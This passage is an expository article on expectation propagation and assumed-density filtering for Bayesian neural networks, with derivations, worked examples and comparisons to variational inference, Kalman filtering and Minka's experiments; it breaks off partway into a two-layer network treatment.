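# Expectation propagation and assumed-density filtering for Bayesian neural networks: expectation backpropagation, probabilistic backpropagation and their limits

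## What is a neural network's posterior, and what does matching its moments mean?

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Expectation propagation (EP) and its simpler forerunner, assumed-density filtering (ADF), are general methods for approximating such distributions. Both replace a complicated distribution with a simple one that has the same mean and variance. In 2014, Daniel Soudry, Itay Hubara and Ron Meir used these methods to develop expectation backpropagation (EBP), a training algorithm for neural networks with binary or real weights. In 2015, José Miguel Hernández-Lobato and Ryan Adams used them to develop probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), which learns a mean and a variance for every weight.

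The motive for using a distribution over weights was that an ordinary network gives little indication of how far to trust its answers. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, list overconfidence among the main limits of ordinary training. They cite a result showing that, for one very common type of network, multiplying an input by ever larger numbers makes the network arbitrarily sure of its answer, however little that input now resembles the training data. A distribution over weights is a possible remedy. Where the data leave the weights undetermined, different plausible weights give different answers, and the spread of those answers measures the uncertainty.

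### From weights to a posterior

A feedforward network is a chain of layers. Each neuron takes the outputs of the layer before it, multiplies each one by an adjustable number (a weight), adds up the products and puts the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The sum, before the nonlinear function acts on it, is the neuron's pre-activation. For a whole layer, with the weights in a matrix W and the previous layer's outputs in a vector h:

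pre-activation g = W h, output = φ(g)

A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Ordinary training produces one good setting of all the weights. It starts from random values, runs some training examples through the network and measures the error of the outputs with a loss function. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule from the last layer back to the first, which gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight in a single sweep. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times. The result is one number per weight, with no record of how tightly the data constrained it.

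The Bayesian treatment starts from a prior, p(w), which is a distribution over the weights w before any data arrive; a typical prior is a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability of the training data D if the weights were w. For regression, the usual likelihood assumes that each observed target equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise. Bayes' rule combines the two into the weight posterior, the distribution over the weights after the training data have had their say:

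p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D), where p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

To predict the output y* for a new input x*, one averages the predictions of all possible networks, each in proportion to its posterior probability. The result is the predictive distribution:

p(y* | x*, D) = ∫ p(y* | x*, w) p(w | D) dw

The spread of the network's predictive distribution comes from noise in the measurements, which more data of the same kind will not remove, and from uncertainty about the weights, which shrinks as data accumulate.

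Nobody can evaluate either formula exactly for a network of any useful size. The integrals run over every weight at once, and the nonlinear functions between the layers rule out a closed formula. A small network with ten inputs, fifty hidden neurons and one output has 601 weights, counting one adjustable offset per neuron, so a grid with only ten values per weight would need 10⁶⁰¹ evaluations of the network. Minka (2001), in *A family of algorithms for approximate Bayesian inference*, the doctoral thesis that introduced EP, calls grid-style integration nearly unbeatable in one dimension but infeasible in many, not least because the integrand is close to zero almost everywhere and most grid points are wasted. *Information Geometry of Message Passing* (Lukashchuk, Yemets and colleagues, 2026) notes that exact inference in Bayesian networks, a broad class of probabilistic model, is NP-hard,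 and that even approximate inference with a guaranteed error is NP-hard in the worst case.

Since p(D) is a constant, we can compare two particular settings of the weights without computing it. But the mean of a weight, its variance and every prediction are integrals over the posterior, and they are just as hard to compute as p(D).

Practical methods therefore approximate the posterior, and two of them will serve as comparisons for EBP and PBP. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples from the posterior by simulating the motion of a particle through the space of weights. Its samples approach the true posterior if it runs long enough, so it is the usual reference on small networks. Variational inference (VI) picks a simple family of distributions and finds the member that maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the data. In the tutorial lecture *Expectation Propagation*, Minka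 (2006) described sampling as slow with predictable accuracy, and fitting a simple distribution as fast with unpredictable accuracy. EP and ADF, like VI, are of the second kind.

### Two directions of the KL divergence

Fitting a simple distribution q to a complicated one p requires some measure of how badly q fits. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, but its value depends on which distribution comes first:

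KL(p ‖ q) = ∫ p(w) log [ p(w) / q(w) ] dw

KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q(w) log [ q(w) / p(w) ] dw

If p is the true distribution and q the approximation, KL(p ‖ q) is usually called the forward divergence and KL(q ‖ p) the reverse. The forward divergence averages log(p/q) over p, and this logarithm becomes very large where p has probability but q is nearly zero. A good q must therefore cover everything p covers, even if it also covers regions where p has almost no probability. The reverse divergence averages log(q/p) over q, so it heavily penalizes putting mass where p has almost none. Matsumoto, Prada and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisal-Rényi Free Energy*, use the common labels "mass-covering" for the forward direction and "mode-seeking" for the reverse, where a mode is a peak of the distribution.

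Within the Gaussian family, minimising the forward divergence comes down to copying the mean and the variance of p. The derivation takes a few lines. Split the logarithm:

KL(p ‖ q) = ∫ p(w) log p(w) dw − ∫ p(w) log q(w) dw

The first integral does not involve q at all. For a single weight, let q have mean μ and variance s, and let the true distribution have mean m and variance v. Writing out the Gaussian density turns the second part, with its minus sign, into

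½ log(2πs) + [ v + (m − μ)² ] / (2s)

For any s, this expression is smallest at μ = m. At μ = m, its derivative with respect to s is 1/(2s) − v/(2s²), which is zero exactly when s = v. The best Gaussian therefore has the same mean and variance as p, and no other feature of p affects the result. This is called moment matching, because the mean and variance are the first two moments of a distribution. The same result holds for many weights together, with the covariance matrix in place of the variance, and *The Degeneracy Distillery* (2026) gives a proof that the minimum is unique. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, states a more general rule that also covers other exponential families, in which the best q matches p on the averages that define q's family.

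There is an obvious catch. To match the moments of the posterior one must know them, and they are among the integrals that nobody can compute. The reverse divergence avoids this, because its average runs over q, which is simple by design, and because the unknown p(D) enters it only as an additive constant:

log p(D) = (lower bound) + KL(q ‖ posterior)

The left side is fixed, so raising the bound lowers the divergence by the same amount. VI therefore uses the reverse direction, which a computer can optimise directly. ADF instead uses the forward direction by matching moments after each example, when the integrals are much easier.

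### One Gaussian for two peaks

For example, a single weight's true distribution might be an equal mixture of N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1), where N(m, v) is a Gaussian with mean m and variance v. The mixture's mean is 0 by symmetry. Its variance is 5, the sum of the variance within each Gaussian (1) and the variance of their means around 0 (4). Moment matching therefore gives N(0, 5), which has the correct mean and variance but a very different shape. It peaks at 0, where the true distribution has a dip, and its density there is more than three times the true density.

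Whether minimising the reverse divergence picks one peak, as it is often said to do, depends in this example on which parameters of q can change. If q's variance is fixed at 1 and only its mean can change, the best fit has a mean of about 1.8 or −1.8, close to one of the peaks, and the optimiser's starting point determines which one it reaches. If the variance can change too, the best fit at this separation is still a broad Gaussian centred on 0, with a variance of about 4.2. Its reverse divergence is roughly 0.23, compared with 0.63 for N(2, 1).

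When the peaks are moved out to −3 and 3, the order reverses. The best centred Gaussian now scores about 0.84 and a Gaussian on one peak about 0.69, which is close to log 2, the penalty for ignoring half of the probability. Moment matching at this separation gives N(0, 10).

So "mode-seeking" describes the reverse divergence only when the peaks are well separated. *Variational Inference in Location-Scale Families* (2024) shows the same switch for a Gaussian whose mean alone varies. With peaks at −1 and 1, the reverse divergence has its minimum at the centre, but with peaks at −10 and 10, the centre is a local maximum. The paper also proves that if the true distribution is symmetric about a point and its logarithm is concave (which rules out separate peaks), minimising the reverse divergence, as VI does, recovers the mean exactly, even when q has the wrong shape.

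VI gets the variance wrong more often than the mean. Minka's lecture compares several methods on a problem with one unknown, the position of an object, and several measurements, some of them irrelevant clutter. The exact posterior variance is 0.360. EP gives 0.311 and a variational method gives 0.171, less than half the exact value, although both methods' means are within two per cent of the exact mean. The direction of the divergence may not explain the whole gap, because the variational method that Minka's thesis applies to the clutter problem also bounds each measurement's contribution separately, which loosens the fit.

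### The factorised Gaussian

A Gaussian over all the weights of a network needs a mean for each weight and a covariance for each pair. For the network with 601 weights that comes to 181,502 numbers, and for a million weights about 500 billion. EBP for real weights, PBP and the simplest forms of VI avoid this with a factorised (or mean-field) Gaussian:

q(w) = N(w₁; m₁, v₁) × N(w₂; m₂, v₂) × … × N(w_d; m_d, v_d)

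The approximation treats the weights as independent and gives each one its own mean and variance. It therefore stores 1,202 numbers for the small network, only twice as many as an ordinary network of the same size.

A factorized approximation loses all correlations between weights, and its variances depend on the direction of the divergence. Suppose the true posterior of two weights is a Gaussian in which each has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Minimizing the forward divergence keeps the variance of each weight at 1, while minimizing the reverse divergence shrinks it to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, the variance of one weight when the other is held fixed.

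| Variance of | True posterior | Factorised, forward KL | Factorised, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| one weight | 1 | 1 | 0.19 |
| sum of the two weights | 3.8 | 2 | 0.38 |
| difference of the two weights | 0.2 | 2 | 0.38 |

The lower rows matter more for prediction because a neuron combines its weights in a weighted sum, its pre-activation. Moment matching gives each weight the correct mean and variance but can still overestimate or underestimate how much such a sum varies. Here it overstates the variability of the difference between the two weights by a factor of ten.

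When the true distribution has several peaks, factorising the approximation also makes it harder to avoid collapse onto one of them. Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, studied an equal mixture of two round Gaussians in the plane, centred at (−m, −m) and (m, m). Their factorised fit by reverse KL collapsed clearly at m = 3, onto a peak that depended on the starting point. They also proved that any factorised optimum must collapse once the peaks are far enough apart, even if each factor can take any shape, including one with two peaks. If each coordinate independently takes values near −m and m, the approximation also puts probability near (−m, m) and (m, −m), where the true distribution has almost none, and reverse KL penalises this heavily. A fit by forward KL keeps the spread of each coordinate, but places probability near those two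 extra points.

A neural network's posterior has many such peaks because its hidden neurons are interchangeable. Swapping two hidden neurons in a layer, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. Fifty hidden neurons can be ordered in 50! ways, so under a prior that treats the neurons alike, each good setting of the weights has up to 50! equally good copies. It is therefore mostly harmless, and arguably desirable, for VI to collapse onto one copy. Matching the moments of the whole posterior exactly would work badly, because averaging over all the copies would give every hidden neuron in a layer the same mean weights. A network with those weights could do no more than one with a single hidden neuron in that layer. In practice, what a moment-matching algorithm learns therefore depends on its initial approximate posterior and on how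 each example changes it.

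## How does assumed-density filtering update a belief one example at a time?

ADF gets around the posterior's intractable integrals by never forming the whole posterior. If the training examples are independent once the weights are given, the likelihood is a product with one factor per example, and Bayes' rule can absorb the factors in turn:

p(w | D) ∝ p(w) × t₁(w) × t₂(w) × … × tₙ(w), where tᵢ(w) = p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)

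The exact product usually grows more complicated with each factor, so taking the factors one at a time does not help by itself. In the clutter problem, every factor is a sum of two terms, one for the object and one for the irrelevant background. The exact posterior after n measurements is therefore a mixture of 2ⁿ Gaussians (Minka, 2001, *Expectation Propagation for Approximate Bayesian Inference*), or about a million for 20 measurements.

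ADF discards this complexity as it goes. It starts with a Gaussian belief, usually the prior, and repeats four steps:

1. Multiply the current Gaussian by the likelihood of one example, and divide by the normaliser Z so that the total probability is one.
2. Compute the mean and variance of the result, the one-step posterior.
3. Project: replace the one-step posterior by the Gaussian with the same mean and variance.
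4. Discard the example and move on to the next.

The integrals in step 2 involve one Gaussian and one likelihood factor, and for many models they have a closed form. They give the exact moments of the one-step posterior, but that posterior contains the errors of all earlier projections. Minka multiplies the normalisers together to estimate p(D), the probability of the whole data set.

### Both updates from one integral

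For a single weight with current belief N(m, v), the normaliser is the probability of the current example averaged over that belief:

Z(m, v) = ∫ t(w) N(w; m, v) dw

The new mean and variance follow from the derivatives of log Z. The Gaussian density itself has the derivatives

∂N/∂m = N × (w − m)/v

∂N/∂v = N × [ (w − m)²/(2v²) − 1/(2v) ]

Put these under the integral sign and divide by Z. Since t(w) N(w; m, v)/Z is the one-step posterior, each integral becomes an average over it, written E:

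∂log Z/∂m = (E[w] − m)/v

∂log Z/∂v = E[(w − m)²]/(2v²) − 1/(2v)

The first line rearranges directly into the update for the mean:

**new mean = m + v (∂log Z/∂m)**

The second gives E[(w − m)²] = v + 2v² (∂log Z/∂v), which is the average squared distance from the old mean. To get the variance around the new mean, subtract the square of the distance the mean has moved:

**new variance = v − v² [ (∂log Z/∂m)² − 2 ∂log Z/∂v ]**

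The derivation does not depend on the form of t(w), so applying ADF to a new model requires only Z, or a good approximation to it, and its two derivatives.

The bracket in the variance update equals −∂²log Z/∂m², because a Gaussian density satisfies ∂N/∂v = ½ ∂²N/∂m². The variance therefore shrinks where log Z curves downwards as a function of m, and grows where it curves upwards. It cannot grow if the logarithm of the likelihood is concave, but it can in the clutter problem. Suppose the belief about the object's position is N(0, 1), the measurement noise has variance 1, and half the readings are background drawn from N(0, 10). A reading of 4 then has only about an 8 per cent chance of coming from the object. ADF moves the mean to 0.17 and raises the variance from 1 to 1.26, because there is now a small chance that the object is much farther away than the earlier belief suggested.

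### The variance as a learning rate

In its standard form (Gabrié, 2019, *Mean-field inference methods for neural networks*), gradient descent moves every weight by the derivative of the loss times a single learning rate η, which the person training the network has to choose. ADF's update for the mean also multiplies a derivative by a step size, but the step size is the variance v.

With a factorised Gaussian the derivation goes through for each weight separately, using the derivatives of one shared Z:

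new mᵢ = mᵢ + vᵢ (∂log Z/∂mᵢ)

Suppose two weights have the same derivative, 0.5, and variances of 1 and 0.01. The first moves by 0.5 and the second by 0.005. So a new example barely changes a weight that earlier examples have made fairly certain, but it can change an uncertain weight a lot. The steps also tend to get smaller as evidence accumulates, without a step-size schedule to tune. This relies on the variances being roughly right. If a variance becomes too small too early, its weight almost stops learning, whatever its mean is.

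### One update by hand

As an example, a classifier with one weight w gives an input x the label +1 with probability Φ(wx), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This function rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The prior on w is N(0, 1), and the first example has input 1 and label +1, so its likelihood is Φ(w).

Φ(w) is also the probability that a standard Gaussian noise term ε falls below w. Z is therefore the probability that ε − w is negative when w is uncertain too, and since ε − w is Gaussian with mean −m and variance 1 + v,

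Z = Φ( m/√(1 + v) )

At m = 0 and v = 1 this gives Z = 0.5, because the prior favours neither label. The derivative of log Z with respect to m is the height of the standard normal curve at zero, 0.3989, divided by 0.5 × √2, which comes to 0.5642. The derivative with respect to v is zero, because at m = 0 the normaliser is 0.5 for every v. The updates are then

new mean = 0 + 1 × 0.5642 = 0.564

new variance = 1 − 1² × (0.5642² − 0) = 0.682

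Both numbers are exact for this step. The one-step posterior is slightly skewed, and the projection loses that skew. The loss has little effect here. Under the Gaussian, the weight is negative with probability 0.247, compared with an exact 0.25. For a second input of 1, the Gaussian predicts the label +1 with probability 0.668, compared with an exact 0.667.

### The Kalman filter, and four routes to the same method

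The projection changes nothing if the one-step posterior is already Gaussian. This happens when the target is linear in the weight, y = wx plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The normaliser is then N(y; mx, vx² + σ²), and the two general updates reduce to

new mean = m + vx (y − mx)/(vx² + σ²)

new variance = vσ²/(vx² + σ²)

These formulas are the measurement step of the Kalman filter, published in 1960 and used by engineers to track moving objects from noisy readings. For a fixed weight, they give the exact posterior after any number of examples, in any order. With x = 1, σ² = 1 and the prior N(0, 1), the variance after n examples is 1/(n + 1), whatever the targets are. Outside the linear case, the variance generally also depends on the targets, as it did with the surprising measurement in the clutter problem.

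In control engineering, Kushner (1967) noted in *Approximations to optimal nonlinear filters* that the optimal filter for a nonlinear system is usually infinite-dimensional, meaning that no finite list of numbers describes the exact belief. Kushner then tried several finite approximations. One way to get a finite filter is to assume a shape for the density and track only its moments, hence the name "assumed-density filtering". Maybeck's *Stochastic Models, Estimation and Control*, a standard control textbook, has a section on conditional moment estimators.

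Others developed the method separately. In statistics, Steffen Lauritzen used it in 1992 for models that mix discrete and continuous variables. In artificial intelligence, Boyen and Koller (1998), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, tracked systems with many interacting parts by replacing the belief, after every time step, with one that treats the parts as independent. The work closest to Bayesian neural networks was Opper and Winther's *A Bayesian approach to on-line learning* (1999), which described learning as alternating between an update for each new example and an optimal projection back into a simple family, and applied this to single-layer neural networks. In *Efficient Approaches to Gaussian Process Classification*, Csato, Fokoue and colleagues, including Opper and Winther, trace the online approach to results in the statistical mechanics of neural networks.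 Minka brought these versions together, along with their various names, which included "online Bayesian learning", "moment matching" and "weak marginalization".

Researchers trained neural networks with Kalman filters well before EBP and PBP. In this approach, the weights are the unknown state and each target is a noisy measurement of them. A network's output is not linear in its weights, so the extended Kalman filter uses slopes from backpropagation to make a linear approximation around the current mean, then applies the ordinary update. Sharad Singhal and Lance Wu trained multilayer networks this way in the late 1980s, and a later textbook chapter, *The Unscented Kalman Filter*, mentions learning a network's weights as one application. The full version keeps a covariance for every pair of weights, and a single example can change all of them.

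Linearising is also cruder than matching moments, because it uses only the function's value and slope at the mean. Suppose a rectified linear unit outputs max(0, w) and the belief about w is N(−0.1, 1). The slope at the mean is zero, so the extended Kalman filter leaves the belief unchanged, whatever the example's target. ADF updates the belief because it averages over the whole distribution, 46 per cent of which lies at positive w.

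This matters more in practice when the function bends strongly within the width of the belief. Kuang and Lin (2025), in *Assumed Density Filtering and Smoothing with Neural Network Surrogate Models*, compared the two approaches on a chaotic model of atmospheric convection, using a trained network to approximate the dynamics. The extended filter's typical error in estimating the current state was 71.1, worse than ignoring the measurements, while the error with layer-by-layer moment matching was 9.76. They deliberately made the test hard by spacing the measurements much further apart in time than is usual for this system, and they do not dispute that the extended filter suits milder problems. They were also estimating a moving state, not training weights. Later Gaussian methods are closer to the early work on training. Examples are the closed-form learning of a single neuron in Huber (2020),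 *Bayesian Perceptron*, and the online training rule in Jones, Chang and Murphy (2024), *Bayesian Online Natural Gradient (BONG)*.

### What an early projection costs

ADF's final belief depends on the order of the examples because each projection depends on the current belief, whereas exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior in any order.

In mild cases, the order of the examples makes little difference. Suppose the one-weight classifier is trained on two examples with input 1, one labelled +1 and the other −1. The exact posterior mean is zero by symmetry. ADF gives a mean of −0.011 if the −1 example comes last and 0.011 if the +1 example does. Its variance is 0.483 in both orders, compared with an exact value of 0.449.

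A more ambiguous example can make ADF much less accurate if it comes first. Suppose it shows that a weight has a size of about 2 but not whether it is positive or negative. Starting from a nearly flat prior, the posterior is an equal mixture of N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1), which ADF replaces with N(0, 5). The next example measures the weight directly as 2, with noise variance 1. This nearly settles the sign, and the exact posterior has mean 1.96 and variance 0.57. ADF instead gets a mean of 1.67 and a variance of 0.83, because its single Gaussian did not preserve the two peaks. If the direct measurement comes first, it gives N(2, 1), and ADF has exactly the right mean and variance after the ambiguous example.

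On the clutter problem, Minka found that three random orderings of one data set produced three different posteriors. Sorting the data made the results especially bad, because the posterior concentrates on one region before data from elsewhere are processed. This harms the variance estimate most. No theory at the time predicted how the result would vary with the order. Even with a good deal of data, a single ADF pass on this problem was clearly less accurate than both a variational method and Laplace's method, which fits a Gaussian to the curvature at the posterior's peak. Both of those methods can go through the data repeatedly.

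Whether early errors fade depends partly on whether the unknown quantity changes over time. Boyen and Koller proved that they fade in a finite system that changes at random. Each random transition multiplies the KL divergence between the true and the approximate belief by at most 1 − γ. Here γ measures how little the next state depends on the current one, and is defined as the smallest overlap between the distributions of next states from any two starting states. If γ is above zero, old errors shrink at every step and the total error stays bounded. A fixed set of weights has no such random transitions. Each state leads only to itself, so the next-state distributions of different states don't overlap, γ is zero, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that errors fade.

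This also limits how far ADF's successes in tracking generalise. *Online Inference for Dynamic Categorical Regression* (Rimella, Fasano and Rebaudo, 2026) used ADF to follow twelve drifting coefficients in a model of people's choices, where the exact posterior is a skewed variant of the Gaussian that takes more computation with every observation. Over ten time steps with about ten observations each, ADF took 7 seconds on average and the exact sampler about 55 hours, and ADF's estimates stayed close to the exact ones. But in that simulation, new noise made up three quarters of each coefficient's variance at every step, so earlier errors had little lasting effect.

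The most encouraging result for fixed weights comes from Opper and Winther, who showed that Gaussian ADF is asymptotically efficient, meaning that with enough new examples its error eventually shrinks as fast as that of the best possible estimator. Such results normally assume that the posterior settles around a single peak, which a multilayer network with interchangeable neurons does not guarantee, and they provide little information about performance on a few hundred examples. Running the same examples through ADF again does not make up for a small data set, because ADF would treat them as new evidence and become overconfident. Correcting an early projection requires some record of what each example contributed, which expectation propagation adds.

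## What did expectation propagation add?

EP's record of each example's contribution comes from a different description of the ADF update. Minka noticed that multiplying the current belief by a suitable approximate factor gives the same Gaussian as multiplying it by the exact likelihood factor and then projecting. That factor, the new belief divided by the old one, is the example's site. After one pass through the data, ADF's belief is therefore exactly the prior times the sites:

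q(w) ∝ p(w) × s₁(w) × s₂(w) × … × sₙ(w)

ADF's result depends on the order of the terms, even though their exact product does not, because ADF computes the early sites from a belief that reflects very little data. EP stores the sites so that it can recompute them later, when the belief reflects all the data.

### Removing and re-estimating a site

Every site starts as the constant 1, so the first belief is the prior. EP then picks an example i and does the following:

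1. Divide the current belief by the site sᵢ. The result is the cavity, which contains the prior and every other example's site.
2. Multiply the cavity by the exact likelihood factor tᵢ. The usual name for the result is the tilted distribution.
3. Compute the mean and variance of the tilted distribution, as in ADF, and take the Gaussian with those moments as the new belief.
4. Divide the new belief by the cavity and store the result as the new sᵢ.

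EP repeats this for all the examples until the sites stop changing. The first pass is identical to ADF, and Minka found that four or five passes were typically enough. Later passes do not count the data twice, because step 1 removes an example's old contribution before step 2 adds the new one.

The divisions are easy for Gaussians if one works with precisions (inverse variances). Let τ = 1/v be the precision and ν = m/v the precision times the mean. Multiplying two Gaussians adds their values of τ and ν, and dividing subtracts them:

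cavity: τ₋ᵢ = τ − τᵢ and ν₋ᵢ = ν − νᵢ

new site: τᵢ = τ_new − τ₋ᵢ and νᵢ = ν_new − ν₋ᵢ

For many correlated weights, a precision matrix replaces τ and a vector replaces ν. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Expectation propagation as a way of life* that the belief stays the same size however many sites go into it.

EP can correct ADF's error in the earlier case of an ambiguous first example. After the example that put a weight near either −2 or 2 and the direct measurement of 2, ADF's variance was 0.83. The corresponding precision of 1.2 is the sum of 0.2 from the ambiguous example's site, which has variance 5, and 1 from the measurement. To revise the ambiguous example, EP subtracts the 0.2, which leaves the cavity N(2, 1). Multiplying this by the exact two-peaked likelihood nearly eliminates the peak at −2 and gives the exact posterior mean of 1.96 and variance of 0.57.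 The site's mean changes from 0 to 1.92 and its variance from 5 to 1.33, so it now roughly matches the likelihood's right-hand peak.

EP is exact here because only one factor is not Gaussian. The one-weight classifier with two contradictory labels has two such factors. Re-estimating the first site once reduces the variance from ADF's 0.483 to 0.451, close to the exact 0.449. It also brings the mean to within 0.002 of the correct value of zero. Further passes remove the remaining error in the mean but leave the variance at 0.451.

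EP reaches a fixed point when the sites stop changing. The Gaussian belief then has the same mean and variance as every tilted distribution, which *Fast Convergent Algorithms for Expectation Propagation Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2010) describes as expectation consistency. This is weaker than matching the moments of the true posterior. Each step minimises the forward KL divergence from one tilted distribution, but Vehtari and colleagues note that this does not guarantee the smallest divergence from the whole posterior.

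### The clutter experiment

Minka tested EP on the clutter problem, again with half the readings drawn from the background, a true position of 2 and a prior of N(0, 100). He compared it with Laplace's method, a variational method, importance sampling and Gibbs sampling on data sets of 20 and 200 readings. He measured the error in two integrals, the posterior mean and p(D), against the number of arithmetic operations. Importance sampling drew positions from the prior and weighted them by their likelihood, while Gibbs sampling alternated between sampling which readings were background and drawing a new position.

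A single ADF pass was less accurate than Laplace's method and the variational method, but after further passes EP was more accurate than both. In well-behaved cases its error was about a tenth of that of Laplace's method, the nearest competitor, for both integrals. EP needed slightly more computation than Laplace's method and much less than sampling. These results come from typical runs on a problem with one unknown, and Minka warned against reading much into the exact shape of EP's curve, since the data and their order affect how fast EP converges and whether it converges at all.

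There is some theory behind the advantage over the variational method. Hjort and Titterington (2026), in *On Expectation Propagation and the Probabilistic Editor in some simple mixture problems*, a paper they wrote in 2010, analysed the clutter problem for large samples. Let r be the probability that a reading x came from the object, given a current estimate m. Once the belief is narrow, the two methods change its precision by approximately

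moment matching: r − r(1 − r)(x − m)²

variational method: r

The variational update omits the second term, which accounts for not knowing whether the reading is background. For an estimate of 2 and a reading of 4, r is about 0.49. The variational method adds 0.49 to the precision, while moment matching subtracts 0.51. Over many readings, moment matching settles on the correct variance, while the variational method settles on one that is too small because it acts as if someone had labelled each reading as object or background. The argument is not fully rigorous, and it concerns a single pass, so strictly it supports only ADF with plenty of data. It is consistent with the example in Minka's lecture, where the variational method's variance is much too small.

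EP crashed on one data set of 20 readings, whose true posterior had three separate peaks. A restricted version of EP did converge, but onto a single peak, as did Laplace's method and the variational method. The error in all three methods' estimates of the mean grew as they iterated. The sampling methods had little difficulty. Neural network posteriors also have many peaks, so similar problems could arise there.

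### The Bayes point machine

Minka's other main test, on the Bayes point machine, was closer to a neural network. The machine is a linear classifier, in effect one neuron whose output is the sign of its pre-activation. In the version tested, the likelihood is 1 for weights that classify every training example correctly and 0 for all others, so the posterior is the prior restricted to those weights that classify every example correctly. The machine classifies new inputs with the posterior mean. EP approximated the posterior with a Gaussian that kept all the correlations between weights. On a toy problem with three training points, the exact variances of the three weights were 0.366, 0.533 and 0.164, and EP gave 0.358, 0.542 and 0.163.

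For real data, the comparison was with the support vector machine (SVM), then a leading classifier, and with the billiard algorithm, which samples weights by bouncing a simulated ball around the region where no mistakes occur. On telling handwritten 3s from 5s with 70 training images, EP had a lower test error than the SVM in 34 of 40 random splits of the data, and a lower error than the billiard algorithm in 28. On four standard data sets, with between 124 and 211 training examples, Minka reported these average error rates over 40 splits:

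| Data set | EP | Billiard | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0.203 | 0.207 | 0.232 |
| Thyroid | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.053 |
| Ionosphere | 0.099 | 0.113 | 0.115 |
| Sonar | 0.140 | 0.147 | 0.129 |

The 40 splits reuse the same few hundred examples, so they are not independent tests. Still, EP at least matched the sampler everywhere, with far less computation.

Copying one of the three toy points ten times made EP less accurate. Repeating a hard constraint does not change which weights satisfy it, so the exact posterior stays the same, and the SVM and billiard solutions did not move. EP's boundary shifted away from the copies because each copy had its own Gaussian site, and together these sites had too much influence. Adding more than ten copies did not increase the error.

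Training time was the bigger obstacle. For the version of the classifier with curved boundaries, it grew with the cube of the number of examples. Extrapolating from measured times, Minka estimated that training on the computers of 2001 would take an hour for 1,000 examples and six weeks for 10,000. The problem also suited EP. When some weights classify every example correctly, those weights form a single connected region, so the posterior has one peak. EP always seemed to converge in these cases.

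### When the iterations fail

EP may not converge. Minka proved that it has at least one fixed point if the likelihood factors are bounded, but it may have several, and the iterations can oscillate or diverge. The fixed points are the stationary points of an energy function, and finding them means minimising over one set of variables while maximising over another. *Fearless Stochasticity in Expectation Propagation* (2024) describes ordinary EP as alternating between single minimisation and maximisation steps, which may not converge. Tom Heskes and Onno Zoeter's double-loop algorithm guarantees convergence by finishing the inner optimisation before every outer step, but according to Vehtari and colleagues it may be far slower.

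Most practitioners use damping instead. They move each site only part of the way to its new value:

τᵢ ← (1 − δ) τᵢ(old) + δ τᵢ(new), and the same for νᵢ

where δ is between 0 and 1. Damping leaves the fixed points where they are and changes only the path towards them. Lukashchuk and colleagues measured its effect on a related message-passing method for series of counts. Without damping, 9 of 20 runs on series of 1,000 points ended in an oscillation between two states, and three runs diverged. With a damping factor of 0.25, all 80 runs across the different series lengths converged, though they took more iterations. *Expectation-Propagation for Bayesian Empirical Likelihood Inference* (2025) uses damping because the early updates are noisy, and it recomputes the overall belief only after updating all the sites, so that the sites can be processed in parallel.

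Damping does not help if a Gaussian is the wrong shape for the posterior. Minka found that when EP failed to converge, it was usually because the approximating family matched the posterior poorly. He advised reconsidering the family before looking for a better optimiser.

Negative variances are a separate fault, though the two often occur together. A site is a ratio of two Gaussians and need not be a probability distribution. If an example makes the belief wider, its site has a negative precision. In the clutter problem, a reading of 4 raised ADF's variance from 1 to 1.26, so the reading's site has a precision of about 0.79 − 1 = −0.21. This value is legitimate and correctly reflects the increased uncertainty, but negative precisions can make the subtraction step fail. Suppose the prior has precision 1 and two sites have precisions 1.5 and −1.2. The belief has a valid precision of 1.3, but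 removing the first site leaves a cavity with precision −0.2. No such Gaussian exists, the normaliser Z is infinite or undefined, and the algorithm stops.

This cannot happen in exact arithmetic if the logarithm of every likelihood factor is concave, because then no example can widen the belief and no site has negative precision. Many of EP's successes are on models of this type. The clutter problem is not of this type, and networks with a hidden layer generally aren't either.

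The simplest fix is to forbid sites with negative variance. Minka tried replacing each negative variance with a very large positive one (10⁸), which makes the site almost flat. EP then converged, but to inaccurate posteriors, because this in effect discarded some of the data. Whenever EP converged with the negative sites left in, the result was better. *Graph Representation Learning and Its Applications to Integer-valued Parameter Estimation* (2026) uses a gentler rule, keeping a site's previous value whenever the update would make its precision negative and damping the other updates. Another option is fractional EP, which removes and replaces only a fraction η of each site. The cavity then keeps some of the example's old contribution, so the updates are less drastic, but the variances tend to be too small.

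### A two-layer network

EP needs the moments of every tilted distribution. Zhou (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Expectation Propagation for Linear Model Extensions*, gives the difficulty of computing them in complex models as one reason why EP remains underused. For a network with a hidden layer they have no closed form. The first full EP treatment of such a network was by Jylänki, Nummenmaa and Vehtari (2013), in *Expectation Propagation for Neural Networks with Sparsity-promoting Priors*, published in final form in 2014. Their network has K hidden units and one output for regression:

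f(x) = u₀ + u₁ g(w₁·x) + … + u_K g(w_K·x)

Here w_k holds the input weights of hidden unit k, the u's are output weights, and g is a smooth S-shaped function.

With K hidden units, a Gaussian with correlations between all the weights would require K-dimensional numerical integration for every example, which quickly becomes impossible as K grows. The paper therefore treats the hidden units as independent of one another and of the output weights, but keeps the correlations among each unit's input weights. Each example's site then splits into one part for each hidden unit, one for the output weights and one for the noise level.

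A hidden unit's part depends on its weights only through the pre-activation w_k·x, so it can be described by two numbers, the value and noise variance of a made-up measurement of that pre-activation. Given these measurements, fitting each hidden unit's weights is an ordinary linear regression. Fitting the output weights is another, with the hidden units' expected outputs as its inputs.

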